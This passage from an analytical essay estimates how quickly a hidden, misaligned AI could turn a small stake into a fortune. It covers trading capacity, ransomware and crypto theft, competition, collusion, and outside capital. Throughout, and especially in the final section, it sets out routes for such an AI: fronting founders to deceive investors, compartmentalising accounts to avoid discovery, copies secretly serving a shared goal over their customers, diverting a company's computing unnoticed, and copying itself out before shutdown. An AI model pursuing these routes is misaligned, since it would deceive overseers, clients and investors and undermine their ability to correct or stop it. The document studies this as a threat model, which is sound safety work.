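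Renaissance has also managed funds for outside investors, with much weaker results than Medallion. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* reported that three of these outside funds held about $26 billion. In 2020, Medallion gained 76 per cent while the outside funds had double-digit losses, according to Fortune. In the first seven months of 2026, two of the outside funds gained 4.5 and 14 per cent, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026).

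Size explains only part of the gap. An investor told Institutional Investor that the funds share software and senior managers, but Medallion holds positions much more briefly and borrows more than the largest outside fund. Still, the comparison suggests that even Renaissance couldn't find a second strategy that was as good as its first and could absorb another $26 billion.

### Returns that fall as a fund grows

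Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, built a model of this problem for investment funds in general. They assume that a fund's costs rise faster than its size, because large trades move prices and a manager with too much money spreads their research too thin. In the simplest version, a manager who actively invests q dollars beats the market by

αq − aq²

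dollars a year. Here α is the return above the market on the first dollar, and a measures how quickly costs rise. The gain is largest at q = α/2a and falls to zero at twice that size.

Suppose α is 6.5 per cent and the best size is $100 million. The manager would then beat the market by $3.25 million a year. With $200 million in the same strategy, the manager would do no better than an index fund, which holds the whole market.

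In the model, investors notice a good manager and add money until they no longer expect to beat the market after fees. If the fee is 1.5 per cent, they give the manager $217 million. The manager actively invests $100 million, puts the other $117 million in the index, and collects $3.25 million in fees. The investors get only the market return, so the manager keeps all the gain from his or her skill.

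This explains how managers can be skilled even though few funds reliably beat the market. Berk and Green adjusted their model until it roughly matched how long US mutual funds survive and how investors react to past returns. They then used it to estimate that about 80 per cent of managers can earn more than their fees on at least the first dollar, and that the average α is 6.5 per cent. These estimates depend on the model being right, because nobody can directly observe a manager's return on the first dollar.

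An AI trading its own money would keep the $3.25 million gain, with no clients to share it with, but everything beyond $100 million would still earn only the market return. An AI that has outgrown its best strategies is therefore not much better at multiplying money than any other rich investor.

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) argues that Berk and Green's model mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its own investment returns. An AI that reinvests its profits would grow this way, so the model is more useful for explaining why capacity is limited than for predicting yearly growth. The square-root law makes the model's basic assumption of rising costs easier to accept, because it supports that assumption with measurements.

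### Ceilings outside trading

An AI can't sell more than its customers want to buy, or take more through crime than its victims have. The table shows yearly totals for several sources of money, including two individual companies, and the share of each that an AI would need to capture to bring in $1 billion a year.

| Source of money | Yearly total | Share needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware payments, 2025 | $820 million to $900 million | more than all of it |
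| Cryptocurrency theft, 2025 | over $3.4 billion | 29% |
| Cursor's sales, annualised, May 2026 | over $4 billion | 25% |
| Medallion's profit on $10 billion at its average return | $6.6 billion | 15% |
| Anthropic's sales, year to September 2026 | about $35 billion | 3% |

These are takings, except in Medallion's case, so an AI would need a larger share to make $1 billion in profit.

Ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, seems to bring in only about $1 billion a year. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites the research company Chainalysis, which had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the figure to reach $900 million as it identified more of them. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, used reports from financial institutions and counted a record $1.1 billion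 in 2023. By either count, an AI would have to displace nearly every existing ransomware group to take in $1 billion a year, unless it could increase total payments.

More attacks don't necessarily increase total ransom payments, so an AI could not assume that its income would rise in line with its number of attacks. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, but Chainalysis' first count of payments for that year was only 1 per cent higher than its first count for 2024, which was $813 million. The share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28 per cent.

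Theft can yield more. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that criminals stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that North Korea accounted for about 59 per cent of it. A single organised actor therefore took about $2 billion in a year, although it had a state behind it, and the value of stolen tokens isn't the same as the money they sell for.

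Some totals look much larger because they count the money passing through a market rather than what anyone earns there. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Most of that money presumably went back to the launderers' clients. If the launderers kept 5 per cent, for instance, their income would be about $4.1 billion. A prediction market's trading volume also overstates earnings because bettors pass the same money back and forth many times.

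For freelance work, the number of jobs required shows the difficulty better than the total size of the market. The more favourable estimate from the Remote Labor Index is a profit of about $98 per attempt. Even at that rate, Claude Fable 5.2 would have to find clients for, and attempt, about 10 million projects a year to make $1 billion. Those clients would also have to tolerate about 6 million failures.

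Current totals can also understate potential revenue, because a new product can create its own market. Anthropic's sales in 2023 were $41 million, so someone judging by that figure would have thought $1 billion a year was far out of reach.

### Working many niches at once

An AI with thousands of copies might not need a large market if it could work in many small ones. In the stock example, a profit of $10,400 on each of 250 trading days comes to $2.6 million a year. An AI that could do this in 384 similar stocks would make $1 billion a year. There are enough stocks, since Sato and Kanazawa counted 1,357 liquid ones in Tokyo alone between 2015 and 2019, though many of them may trade much less than $100 million a day. Making hundreds of correct predictions every day would be harder than finding the stocks. If the predicted gains were half as large, the AI would need 3,072 stocks to make the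 same profit.

To keep growing exponentially, an AI would also have to enter new niches faster and faster. Suppose each niche can absorb $10 million and the AI doubles its money every three months. By the time it has $1 billion, it needs 100 niches, and it has to enter 50 of them in the three months before that, or about one every two days.

The later niches will usually be worse, because a sensible AI starts with the best ones it can find. Total profit depends heavily on how much worse they are. Suppose the best niche earns $10 million a year, the tenth-best a tenth of that, the hundredth-best a hundredth, and so on. If each niche costs $100,000 a year to run, only the first 100 are worth entering, and together they make a profit of about $42 million a year.

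Copies might make each niche much cheaper to run. Suppose the cost per niche falls to $10,000, slightly more than it costs to run a cheap agent for a year. The AI can then enter 1,000 niches, but its profit rises only to about $65 million because the additional 900 are so small.

The AI would make much more if earnings fell only with the square root of the rank, so that the hundredth-best niche still earned a tenth as much as the best. At a cost of $100,000 per niche, it would enter 10,000 niches and make $985 million. At $10,000, it would enter a million niches and make almost $10 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the value of having many copies depends heavily on how quickly the opportunities get worse. Opportunities would probably get worse more slowly for an AI that could do most kinds of paid work, since it could move from one occupation to the next without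 losing much skill.

Human investors' results offer some evidence that spreading money across markets has limits, because strategies that look separate can lose money at the same time. Multistrategy hedge funds are designed to make money in many markets under almost any conditions, but News Anyway reports that most of them lost money in July 2026.

Even weak links between strategies remove much of the benefit. With N equally good strategies, and a correlation of ρ between the returns of every pair, the Sharpe ratio of the whole is

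√(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

times the ratio of one strategy. If the correlation is 0.2, ten strategies raise the ratio by a factor of only 1.9, compared with 3.2 if they were unrelated, and no number of them can raise it by more than 2.2. Strategies found by copies of one model would probably be linked in this way, and rivals looking for the same profits would reduce the returns further.

Each niche the AI enters adds costs for research, software and monitoring for changes. Copying itself would largely solve Berk and Green's problem of a manager with too little attention, but the AI would still have to pay for the computing. Many niches also require an account, a licence or a human helper, which the AI would have to arrange again for each new line of business.

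Every account and helper also gives someone another way to discover the AI. If each niche had a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing the whole operation, the yearly chance of exposure would be about 10 per cent with ten niches and 63 per cent with 100. The AI could reduce this danger by giving each niche separate accounts and helpers, so that one discovery didn't lead to the others. But it would then have trouble moving profits from full niches to new ones, because every transfer would leave a link an investigator could follow.

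## What happens to returns when many AI agents compete?

An AI that could earn good money would probably have many equally skilled rivals. The developer of a capable model usually sells access to it, and other developers often catch up within months. These rivals could take most of a market's profit long before the AI reached the market's capacity.

If one seller earns more than its costs, others with the same skill can enter the market, and they keep entering until the surplus is gone. Economists call this the free-entry argument. Suppose a copy of an AI costs $1 an hour to run and customers pay $20 an hour for its work. Another operator with an equally good model offers the same work for $18, and a third for $15. The price keeps falling until it covers only the running cost and an ordinary return on the money invested. Customers get the rest of the benefit through lower prices.

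Under free entry, an AI's money therefore grows at about the same rate as anyone else's, and greater intelligence doesn't help if every rival has it too. If the ordinary return is 10 per cent a year, turning $1,000 into $1 billion takes 145 years.

New entrants also need computing power, so they can raise an AI's costs as well as lower its prices. A copy of the AI that brings in $5 an hour and keeps $1.08 after renting its chip would keep nothing if the price of its work fell by 10 per cent and the chip's rent rose by 15 per cent.

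The argument fails if rivals are less skilled, can't enter, or cooperate instead of competing.

### Sharing a market with equal rivals

The Cournot model, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, shows how quickly profit falls as rivals arrive. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price depends on total sales Q:

price = a − bQ

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how much the price drops with each extra unit sold. If every unit costs c to produce, a firm with no rivals does best by selling (a − c)/2b units, which earns it the monopoly profit

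M = (a − c)²/4b

With n equal firms, each sells (a − c)/((n + 1)b) units, and their total profit is

4n/(n + 1)² × M

Total profit falls because a firm that sells one more unit gets the full price for it, while its rivals bear most of the loss from the lower price. The table gives each quantity as a percentage of its level under monopoly.

| Number of sellers | Total profit | Profit of each seller | Profit per unit sold |
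|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 3.3% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 0.04% | 2% |

The last column matters most for an AI that grows by buying hardware for more copies of itself. If each copy nets $20 an hour and a new copy needs a $30,000 chip, the population doubles every 43 days. If $20 is the monopoly profit, each copy nets $3.64 an hour with ten sellers, and doubling takes about eight months. Growing from one copy to $1 billion of hardware would then take almost ten years instead of 21 months.

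The model can also estimate how many rivals will enter. If each seller has to pay a fixed cost F to operate in the market, entry stops at about

n = 2√(M/F) − 1

A niche with a monopoly profit of $10 million a year and a fixed cost of $100,000 attracts 19 sellers, each earning just enough to cover its fixed cost. If AI copies reduce the fixed cost to $10,000, the niche attracts 62 sellers, and each still makes almost no profit after covering it. Cheaper copies would let a lone AI work in many more niches, but its rivals could enter those niches too.

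Under Cournot competition, profits fall fairly gradually as more sellers enter. If sellers compete on price instead, and each can serve every customer, two rivals with the same product and costs are enough to push the price down to cost. The market for AI labour could come close to this, since an operator can start new copies within minutes if chips are available to run them.

### Trading strategies that other people learn

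The stock market has a long record of what happens when a profitable strategy becomes public. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 characteristics, such as a company's size, that earlier research had linked to later stock returns. For most of these, the paper calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. It then compared returns in the years the original research covered, between the end of that research's data and its publication, and after publication.

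The strategies earned an average of 0.58 per cent a month in the original data. Returns were 26 per cent lower after that data ended but before publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Statistical flukes explain at most the first drop, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest, at least 32 per cent of the original return, to investors who learned about the strategies and traded on them. Money would double in about ten years at the original return, but would take 22 years at the average return after publication, 0.26 per cent a month.

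The profits shrank but didn't disappear, even though the periods after publication averaged 13 years. They shrank least in stocks that were hard to trade or unusually risky, which competing investors had more reason to avoid.

AI traders might compete profits away much faster than these investors did, because they wouldn't need years to read and test academic research. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng, 2026) models a market where many investors use similar AI systems trained on the same data. They all spot a mispriced asset at once, and their combined orders correct the price before any of them can profit. Nobody has yet shown that real markets behave this way. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, treats faster decay of profits as a plausible risk.

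### Paying to be first

In some markets, competition makes the prize more expensive to win but no smaller. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015) describes a study by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim of a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 index of US shares. Their prices move together over a minute or more, but one can move a few milliseconds before the other. A fast enough trader can then buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and make a nearly certain profit.

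The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. Opportunities remained just as profitable, but the cost of being fast enough to capture them changed. A private company built a $300 million cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave towers were faster. In Budish and his co-authors' model, firms spend as much on speed as they gain from it.

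A language model can't write a reply in 7 milliseconds. It could write trading software that reacts in time, but the software would need the same expensive connections as its rivals. An AI with a few thousand dollars couldn't afford them.

We can roughly estimate how much such races can waste with a standard model of contests, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In this model, n equal rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Ten rivals would spend 90 per cent of the prize, and each would have an expected profit of 1 per cent of it.

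Cryptocurrency traders have a similar race, which a newcomer with little money can enter more easily. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studies bots that trade on decentralised exchanges, where programs on a blockchain carry out the trades. In November 2018, for example, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token at the normal price and sold it to that person in a single transaction. The blockchain cancels such a transaction if any part fails, so the bot can't get stuck with tokens it can't sell.

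Several bots often find the same opportunity and compete for it by offering higher fees to miners, who decide the order of transactions. In one auction that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot topped its rival's new bid after 55 milliseconds. Every increase in the winning fee moves profit from the bot to the miner.

The available revenue was also small. Daian and colleagues counted at least $6 million in total revenue from these trades by early 2019, before fees. They included only the type that was easiest to measure, but even a total many times larger would not have brought a single bot close to $1 billion.

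### Language models in the same market

Language models can reduce mispricing when many of them trade in the same market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with a single asset, a market maker who set its price, and a mix of language models and traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of language models rose, the gap between the asset's price and its true value shrank steadily. This happened with all three models tested, two versions of Claude and one of Gemini. A trader who knows the true value profits from that gap, so each additional language model probably left less profit for the others. There were also fewer random traders to win money from.

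*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, all running the same Qwen model, that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. They could trade 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them. Since a memecoin pays no income, traders as a group can't take out more money than they put in. If the agents traded mostly with one another, their average profit must have been about zero before fees, however good the model was.

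Even without other AIs, an agent in the stock market faces professional investors who have already taken the easy profits. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that some agents beat a fund tracking the S&P 500, but no run had a significant alpha, the part of a return that market exposure doesn't explain. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any agent, and the agents' trades were no better than random picks from the same sectors. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall 2022 from its training, but it didn't profit when it traded in that year's market.

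Competition between current models doesn't always work as well as the theory predicts. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) placed language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, based on a 1962 experiment. Prices approached the competitive level less reliably than they do with human traders. A better trader could make some profit in such a market, but only until other good traders arrived.

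### Could AI agents cooperate instead?

Rivals can keep more of a market's profit if they all agree to sell less, and language models sometimes do this without being told to. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two GPT-4 agents ran competing firms in nine simulations of 300 rounds each. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit, but both held back production, and they typically earned more than the Cournot model predicts for two competing firms.

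*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found similar behaviour in much simpler trading programs. In its main simulations, two programs are given the true value of an asset and learn by trial and error how much of it to trade. Heavy trading moves the price toward the true value and reduces both programs' profits, so they earn more if both trade less.

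When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish each other for trading too much. If the price moved more than usual, both traded heavily for a round or two, which cost them money, and then cut back again. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared because neither could detect when the other had traded too much.

In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also traded cautiously, but by mistake. Heavy trading sometimes led to a large loss through bad luck, and afterwards the program tended to avoid heavy trading, so it never learned that heavy trading was profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

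Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement and that these programs had none. That may matter legally, but the programs still earned the extra profit.

The extra profit was only about 10 per cent in the market with little random trading. The Cournot model helps explain why. In that model, two competing sellers together earn 89 per cent of the monopoly profit, so even perfect cooperation would raise their profit by only 12.5 per cent. Ten sellers could triple their profit by cooperating, but larger groups find it harder to cooperate. Dou and colleagues tested groups of two to nine traders and found that cooperation generally weakened as the group grew. In the market with little random trading, the decline began only at four traders.

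Their programs also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, while the GPT-4 agents were cooperating within 300 rounds. More capable models might learn to cooperate even faster, especially if they could communicate.

Copies that share a goal and pool their money don't need to learn to cooperate, because they are effectively one seller. The number of rivals in a market therefore depends on how many independent owners or goals there are. A thousand copies working for a thousand different customers would compete, unless they secretly put a common goal ahead of their customers' profits.

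Even then, they would face rivals outside the group. Suppose a market has ten equal sellers, and five of them are copies of one AI that start acting as a single firm. In the Cournot model, the five's combined profit falls from 17 per cent of the monopoly profit to 8 per cent, because they sell less to raise the price and the other five respond by selling more. At least nine of the ten would have to join before the group's combined profit rose.

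The copies could avoid this loss by selling as much as before and cooperating only on other things, such as research or deciding which copy gets the next investment. But then they wouldn't raise prices. Even if a group controlled a whole market, its high prices would attract new sellers.

### How long a head start lasts

An AI that is well ahead of its rivals can keep its profits until they catch up. The Remote Labor Index roughly illustrates this. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds about twice as often as the next best model. At $150 an attempt, each acceptably completed freelance job costs $363 with Fable 5.2 and $704 with the next best model.

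The jobs pay $600 on average, so Fable 5.2 makes $237 on each acceptable job, while the next best model loses money. Fable 5.2 would then compete only with human freelancers. Once other models could do the work for less than $600, they would start to push the price down. When they matched Fable 5.2's success rate, the price could fall to $363, leaving Fable 5.2 with no profit.

This might take only a few months. The best score on the index doubled about every 3.4 months between October 2025 and July 2026. If the next best model improved at the same rate, it would break even within a month and match Fable 5.2's current score in a little over three months.

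The leading model's recent history suggests a similar window. Claude Fable 5 held the record in July, and by November at least two models had beaten its score. A copy of Fable 5 stolen in July, with no way to improve itself, would have lost its lead within four months.

Open models, whose files anyone can download, might take longer to catch up, but they make entry much easier. An operator needs only enough computing power to run them, and no developer can cut off access. The gap between leading and open models varies by task, so the table uses a range of assumed head starts.

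| Head start | Growth if money doubles every month | Growth if money doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| 12 months | 4,096-fold | 16-fold |

None of these would take an AI from $1,000 to $1 billion. In the best case it would end up with about $4 million. An AI that already had $100 million would need only tenfold growth to reach $1 billion, which a 12-month lead allows at either speed. A short lead is therefore far more useful to an AI that is already rich.

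A lead could last longer if the AI kept improving itself, or if the lead came from a model that only its developer could use. In the second case, the lead would shrink as soon as the developer started selling the model.

### When competition matters less

Competition slows an AI's growth less when demand rises faster than rivals can expand. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly even though OpenAI and others sold similar models. But fast-growing sales don't guarantee profits, and Anthropic mostly ran at a loss.

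Companies can also protect their profits with patents, trusted brands and long contracts. A misaligned AI in hiding would have trouble using any of these. It would have to rely on being better than its rivals or on knowing something they didn't, so it would be more exposed to new entrants than a legal company with the same skills.

Theft avoids the problem of falling prices, because a stolen dollar is worth the same however many thieves there are. But thieves with equally good models would tend to find the same security weaknesses, and the first to exploit one might leave nothing for the others. The owners of the money could also use those models to fix some of the weaknesses before any thief found them.

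## How much does other people's money speed things up?

An actor that can attract investors or lenders can spend money before earning it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 and $131.7 billion six months later. These holdings doubled every 2.2 months on average, slightly faster than the company's revenue grew even in its best quarter. thezvi puts Anthropic's cash flow for those six months at $3.9 billion, so about $107 billion of the increase probably came from outside. Anthropic would need more than 27 years to earn that much at the operating profit of its only profitable quarter.

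Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic earned over $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, while its operations lost $693 million.

There are four main ways to raise outside money, and they differ most in how closely somebody examines the person asking for it.

| Channel | What the funder gets | Usual time | Checks on the seller or borrower | Who controls the money afterwards |
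|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture equity | shares in a private company | weeks to months | investors examine the founders, the business and its legal ownership | managers, often with investors on the board |
| Debt | a promise of repayment with interest | days to months | lenders examine income, assets and guarantors | the borrower, within the terms of the loan |
| Token sale | digital tokens, often with no claim on profits | hours to months | few, unless a regulator or exchange steps in | whoever holds the wallet's secret key |
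| Public listing | shares that anyone can trade | several months, usually after years in business | banks, auditors and a regulator examine the company, which publishes its accounts | managers, under a board and shareholder votes |

### Venture equity

Venture investors buy new shares in a private company, and the company's managers can then spend the money. Investors who change their minds can't normally demand it back. They have to find someone else to buy their shares.

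A business may be able to raise billions of dollars before it has any revenue or products. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, launched in February 2025 and had neither when it announced that July that it had raised about $2 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*. *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025) reports that this was a record for a seed round, which is usually a start-up's first substantial funding. Someone starting with $1,000 would have had to double it every week to reach $2 billion in the same five months.

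The investors were mainly paying for people. In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), the investor Don Butler suggests the price could make sense because a company such as Microsoft might pay one or two billion dollars just to hire Murati and her team. Start-up investors usually have a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before the founders receive anything. These investors could therefore hope to recover their $2 billion if the business failed, and they would own part of the next Google if it succeeded.

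This reasoning no longer holds when the people leave. In January 2026 Murati fired a co-founder, several researchers quit, and OpenAI hired four of the five who left that week. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that the departures could jeopardise a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation.

A hidden AI has no well-known team for Microsoft to hire, so its investors would not have that protection. To persuade them, the AI would need a product, paying customers, and a human to pose as the founder and answer their questions. That might be enough to raise a few million dollars, but it would be much slower than Murati's route.

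A company can also raise far more than its business turns out to be worth. According to Ámbito, the online events platform Hopin raised $525 million in two rounds between November 2020 and March 2021. It later sold its events business for at most $50 million. An AI that only wanted money to spend could use money from enthusiastic investors even if the business later failed, though investors who thought the company had deceived them could sue.

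Venture capital firms also have limited money. To invest as much as Anthropic wanted, firms such as Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed had to raise new funds and ask their own clients to invest alongside them, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat*. Much of Anthropic's money came instead from large corporations, which can have other interests in the company. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for computing.

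### What founders give up

Each time a company sells new shares, its existing owners are left with a smaller part of it. This is dilution. If new investors receive a fraction d of the company in each of k rounds, a founder who started with all of it keeps

(1 − d)ᵏ

Suppose a founder sells 20 per cent of a company in each of four rounds, and the valuation rises tenfold between rounds.

| Round | Valuation after the round | Money raised | Founder's share | Founder's stake |
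|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $2 million | 80% | $8 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $20 million | 64% | $64 million |
| 3 | $1 billion | $200 million | 51% | $512 million |
| 4 | $10 billion | $2 billion | 41% | $4.1 billion |

The company has received $2.2 billion, perhaps without ever making a profit. Its valuation has doubled ten times since the first funding round. The whole company is worth 2.4 times as much as the founder's stake, so the founder has lost only 1.3 doublings by not owning all of it.

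Even heavy dilution sets founders back by only a few doublings. If Anthropic's seven founders started with the whole company, their combined share has fallen from 100 per cent to about 9 per cent, a loss of 3.5 doublings. A funding round that dilutes a founder's stake by 20 per cent leaves the founder richer if the new money makes the company worth over 25 per cent more than it would otherwise have been. For an AI that wants to grow quickly, giving up part of the company is therefore a small loss, and losing control of it would matter more.

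### How founders keep control

With ordinary shares, the founder in the example loses the majority of votes in the fourth round. Many technology companies avoid this by giving founders shares with extra votes. If a founder owns a fraction s of the company, each of the founder's shares carries v votes, and every other share carries one, the founder's part of the vote is

vs / (vs + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry 100 votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs slightly less than 1 per cent of the company to hold a majority of the votes. A founder who sold 20 per cent of the company in each round would lose control in the 21st round, rather than in the fourth, as would happen with one vote per share.

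Thinking Machines Lab's founding team was due to receive shares with 100 times the usual votes. The Information also reported, from documents shown to potential investors, that Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With four other directors, she would have five of the nine votes.

Few founders can get terms like these. One investor told Garfinkle that he had seen only one other board arrangement like it in 25 years, and another thought most investors would refuse it because a board that can't outvote the founder can't act as a check. Investors can also insist on ordinary terms in a later round if the company does badly. A little-known founder fronting for an AI would probably have to accept investors on the board from the start.

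Anthropic's arrangement is even less sensitive to dilution. The special share that its founders control carries 50.1 per cent of the vote however many new shares the company issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to use it. Four founders who together own about 5 per cent of the company can therefore decide most shareholder votes, although the separate trust still elects most of the board. Google and Amazon receive shares with no vote on ordinary matters.

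Arrangements like this could help an AI that influences a company through its leaders, because it would need to persuade fewer people and other shareholders couldn't overrule those leaders. But extra votes don't protect anyone from the law. Lee's *Inside Private Tech Voting Structures* reports that insiders at the blood-testing company Theranos had 100 votes per share. A US jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

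### Debt

A borrower keeps all its shares but has to repay the money with interest. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields around 8.5 per cent a year, according to thezvi. Suppose an AI has $1 million, borrows $4 million at that rate, and earns 20 per cent on the full $5 million. It makes $1 million and keeps $660,000 after paying $340,000 in interest. That is a 66 per cent return on its own money, which matches the Medallion fund's average return. If it loses 20 per cent instead, it loses all of its own $1 million and still owes the interest.

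An AI in hiding would be unlikely to get such a loan. Lenders want a borrower they can take to court, and for large sums they often want someone else to guarantee the debt. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

Long contracts give a trusted company something like credit. Anthropic has agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. That is 3.6 times the cash and investments it held in June. Suppliers can plan and build capacity for Anthropic now because they expect it to pay later. A customer they couldn't identify would probably have to pay in advance.

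Some programs on blockchains lend without checking the borrower's identity, but they typically require collateral worth more than the loan. If a program lends up to 75 per cent of the collateral's value, an AI can spend each loan on more collateral and borrow again, until it holds at most four times its own money. All of this would be in tokens that the program accepts and can sell if their price falls. Borrowing this way lets the AI take bigger risks with its money, but to spend any of the loans on computing, it would have to hold less collateral.

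### Token sales

Selling tokens is probably the easiest way for an AI to raise money without a human front. The seller creates tokens on a blockchain and sells some of them to the public for cryptocurrency. Buyers may get access to a service or a vote on how it develops, but they often have no claim on its profits. The payments go straight into the seller's wallet, no bank can reverse them, and no board has to approve how the seller spends them.

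The seller can also keep most of the tokens. If buyers pay $20 million for a fifth of them, the remaining four-fifths are worth $80 million at the same price, although the seller can rarely sell them all at that price.

People have funded token projects whose developers hid their names, so lacking a legal identity wouldn't prevent an AI from raising money this way. The hard part is persuading strangers to buy. Anyone can issue a token within minutes, so buyers have a huge number to choose from, and an anonymous developer can disappear with their money. An AI could write working software for its project and promote it through thousands of online accounts, but rival sellers could use AI to do the same.

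Estimating how much an unknown seller could expect to raise is difficult, because failed sales get much less attention than successful ones. A very large sale would be more likely to interest regulators, who may treat the tokens as a kind of share and require the seller to register. Some exchanges would want to know who was behind a token before listing it. An AI might therefore find it much easier to raise $1 million anonymously than $1 billion.

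### Public listings

A stock-market listing can raise far more than the other channels, but only for a company willing to let people examine it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company issued about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the public offering, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The founders sold nearly all the rest.

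Anthropic itself therefore received about $105 billion before fees, three times its revenue over the year to September. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and similar claims, so it sold only about 7 per cent of its shares to raise this money.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the company's valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day, before the shares closed at $97.17, which valued it at $1.8 trillion. If Anthropic could have sold its 956 million public shares at the closing price, it would have received $13.5 billion more than it raised. But it might not have found enough buyers at that price, and companies commonly set a lower price to make sure they sell all the shares.

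The amount a listing can raise also depends on its timing. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares on 5 November, some were considering $1.1 trillion. At that valuation, selling 7 per cent of the company would have raised $77 billion.

Anthropic took five and a half months to go public, from submitting a draft filing to the US regulator on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) to the first day of trading on 19 November. By then the company was almost six years old and had 22 banks working on the sale. Its 335-page prospectus stated exactly how many shares the founders held. It also disclosed that one director and his wife might buy up to $3 million of shares through a trust, Financial Express reports. An AI that secretly controlled a company's main shareholder would need that person to keep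 lying to banks, auditors and the regulator, and any of them could uncover the arrangement.

### Managing money for other people

An asset manager invests clients' money. The total can grow very quickly because a manager who has done well attracts new clients, but that growth is a poor measure of how fast the manager is making money.

Suppose a fund starts the year with $100 million and earns 20 per cent. The manager takes a fifth of the $20 million profit, which leaves $116 million. Impressed clients then add $884 million. The fund has grown tenfold to $1 billion, while the manager has earned $4 million. Anyone who mistook the fund's growth for its return would put the year's return at 900 per cent instead of 20.

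An AI with no record of success could manage a large sum if enough people used the same trading software. If a million customers each let it invest $1,000, it would manage $1 billion without having to double its money once. If the copies serving different customers secretly shared a goal, they could all buy the same company's shares or support the same token.

An AI managing clients' money would have less control over it than a company has over money from selling shares. Clients can usually withdraw, sometimes at short notice, and are most likely to do so after losses. They also give a manager permission only to invest their money, so unless the AI stole from them, it could spend only its share of the profits on itself, for example to rent chips.

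### Working inside a legitimate company

A misaligned AI has the best access to outside capital when honest people raise the money. Investors can check a real company's founders, shares and accounts and find nothing wrong, even if the company relies on an AI with aims of its own. The AI then doesn't need an identity, a front or a stake in the company.

An AI could also use a company's resources without taking money out. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If an AI at a company of that size helped decide which projects got computing power, and could steer 1 per cent of it towards its own ends, it would get $89 million worth in six months. An AI starting with $1,000 would have to double its money more than 16 times to buy that much.

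Stealing even a small part of such a company's cash would be harder, since large payments normally need approval and leave records. Computing power may be easier to misuse because it is already running, and an unnecessary experiment can look like a reasonable one. The AI would still depend on staff not noticing. If they switched it off, it would lose everything unless it had already moved a copy of itself or some money elsewhere.

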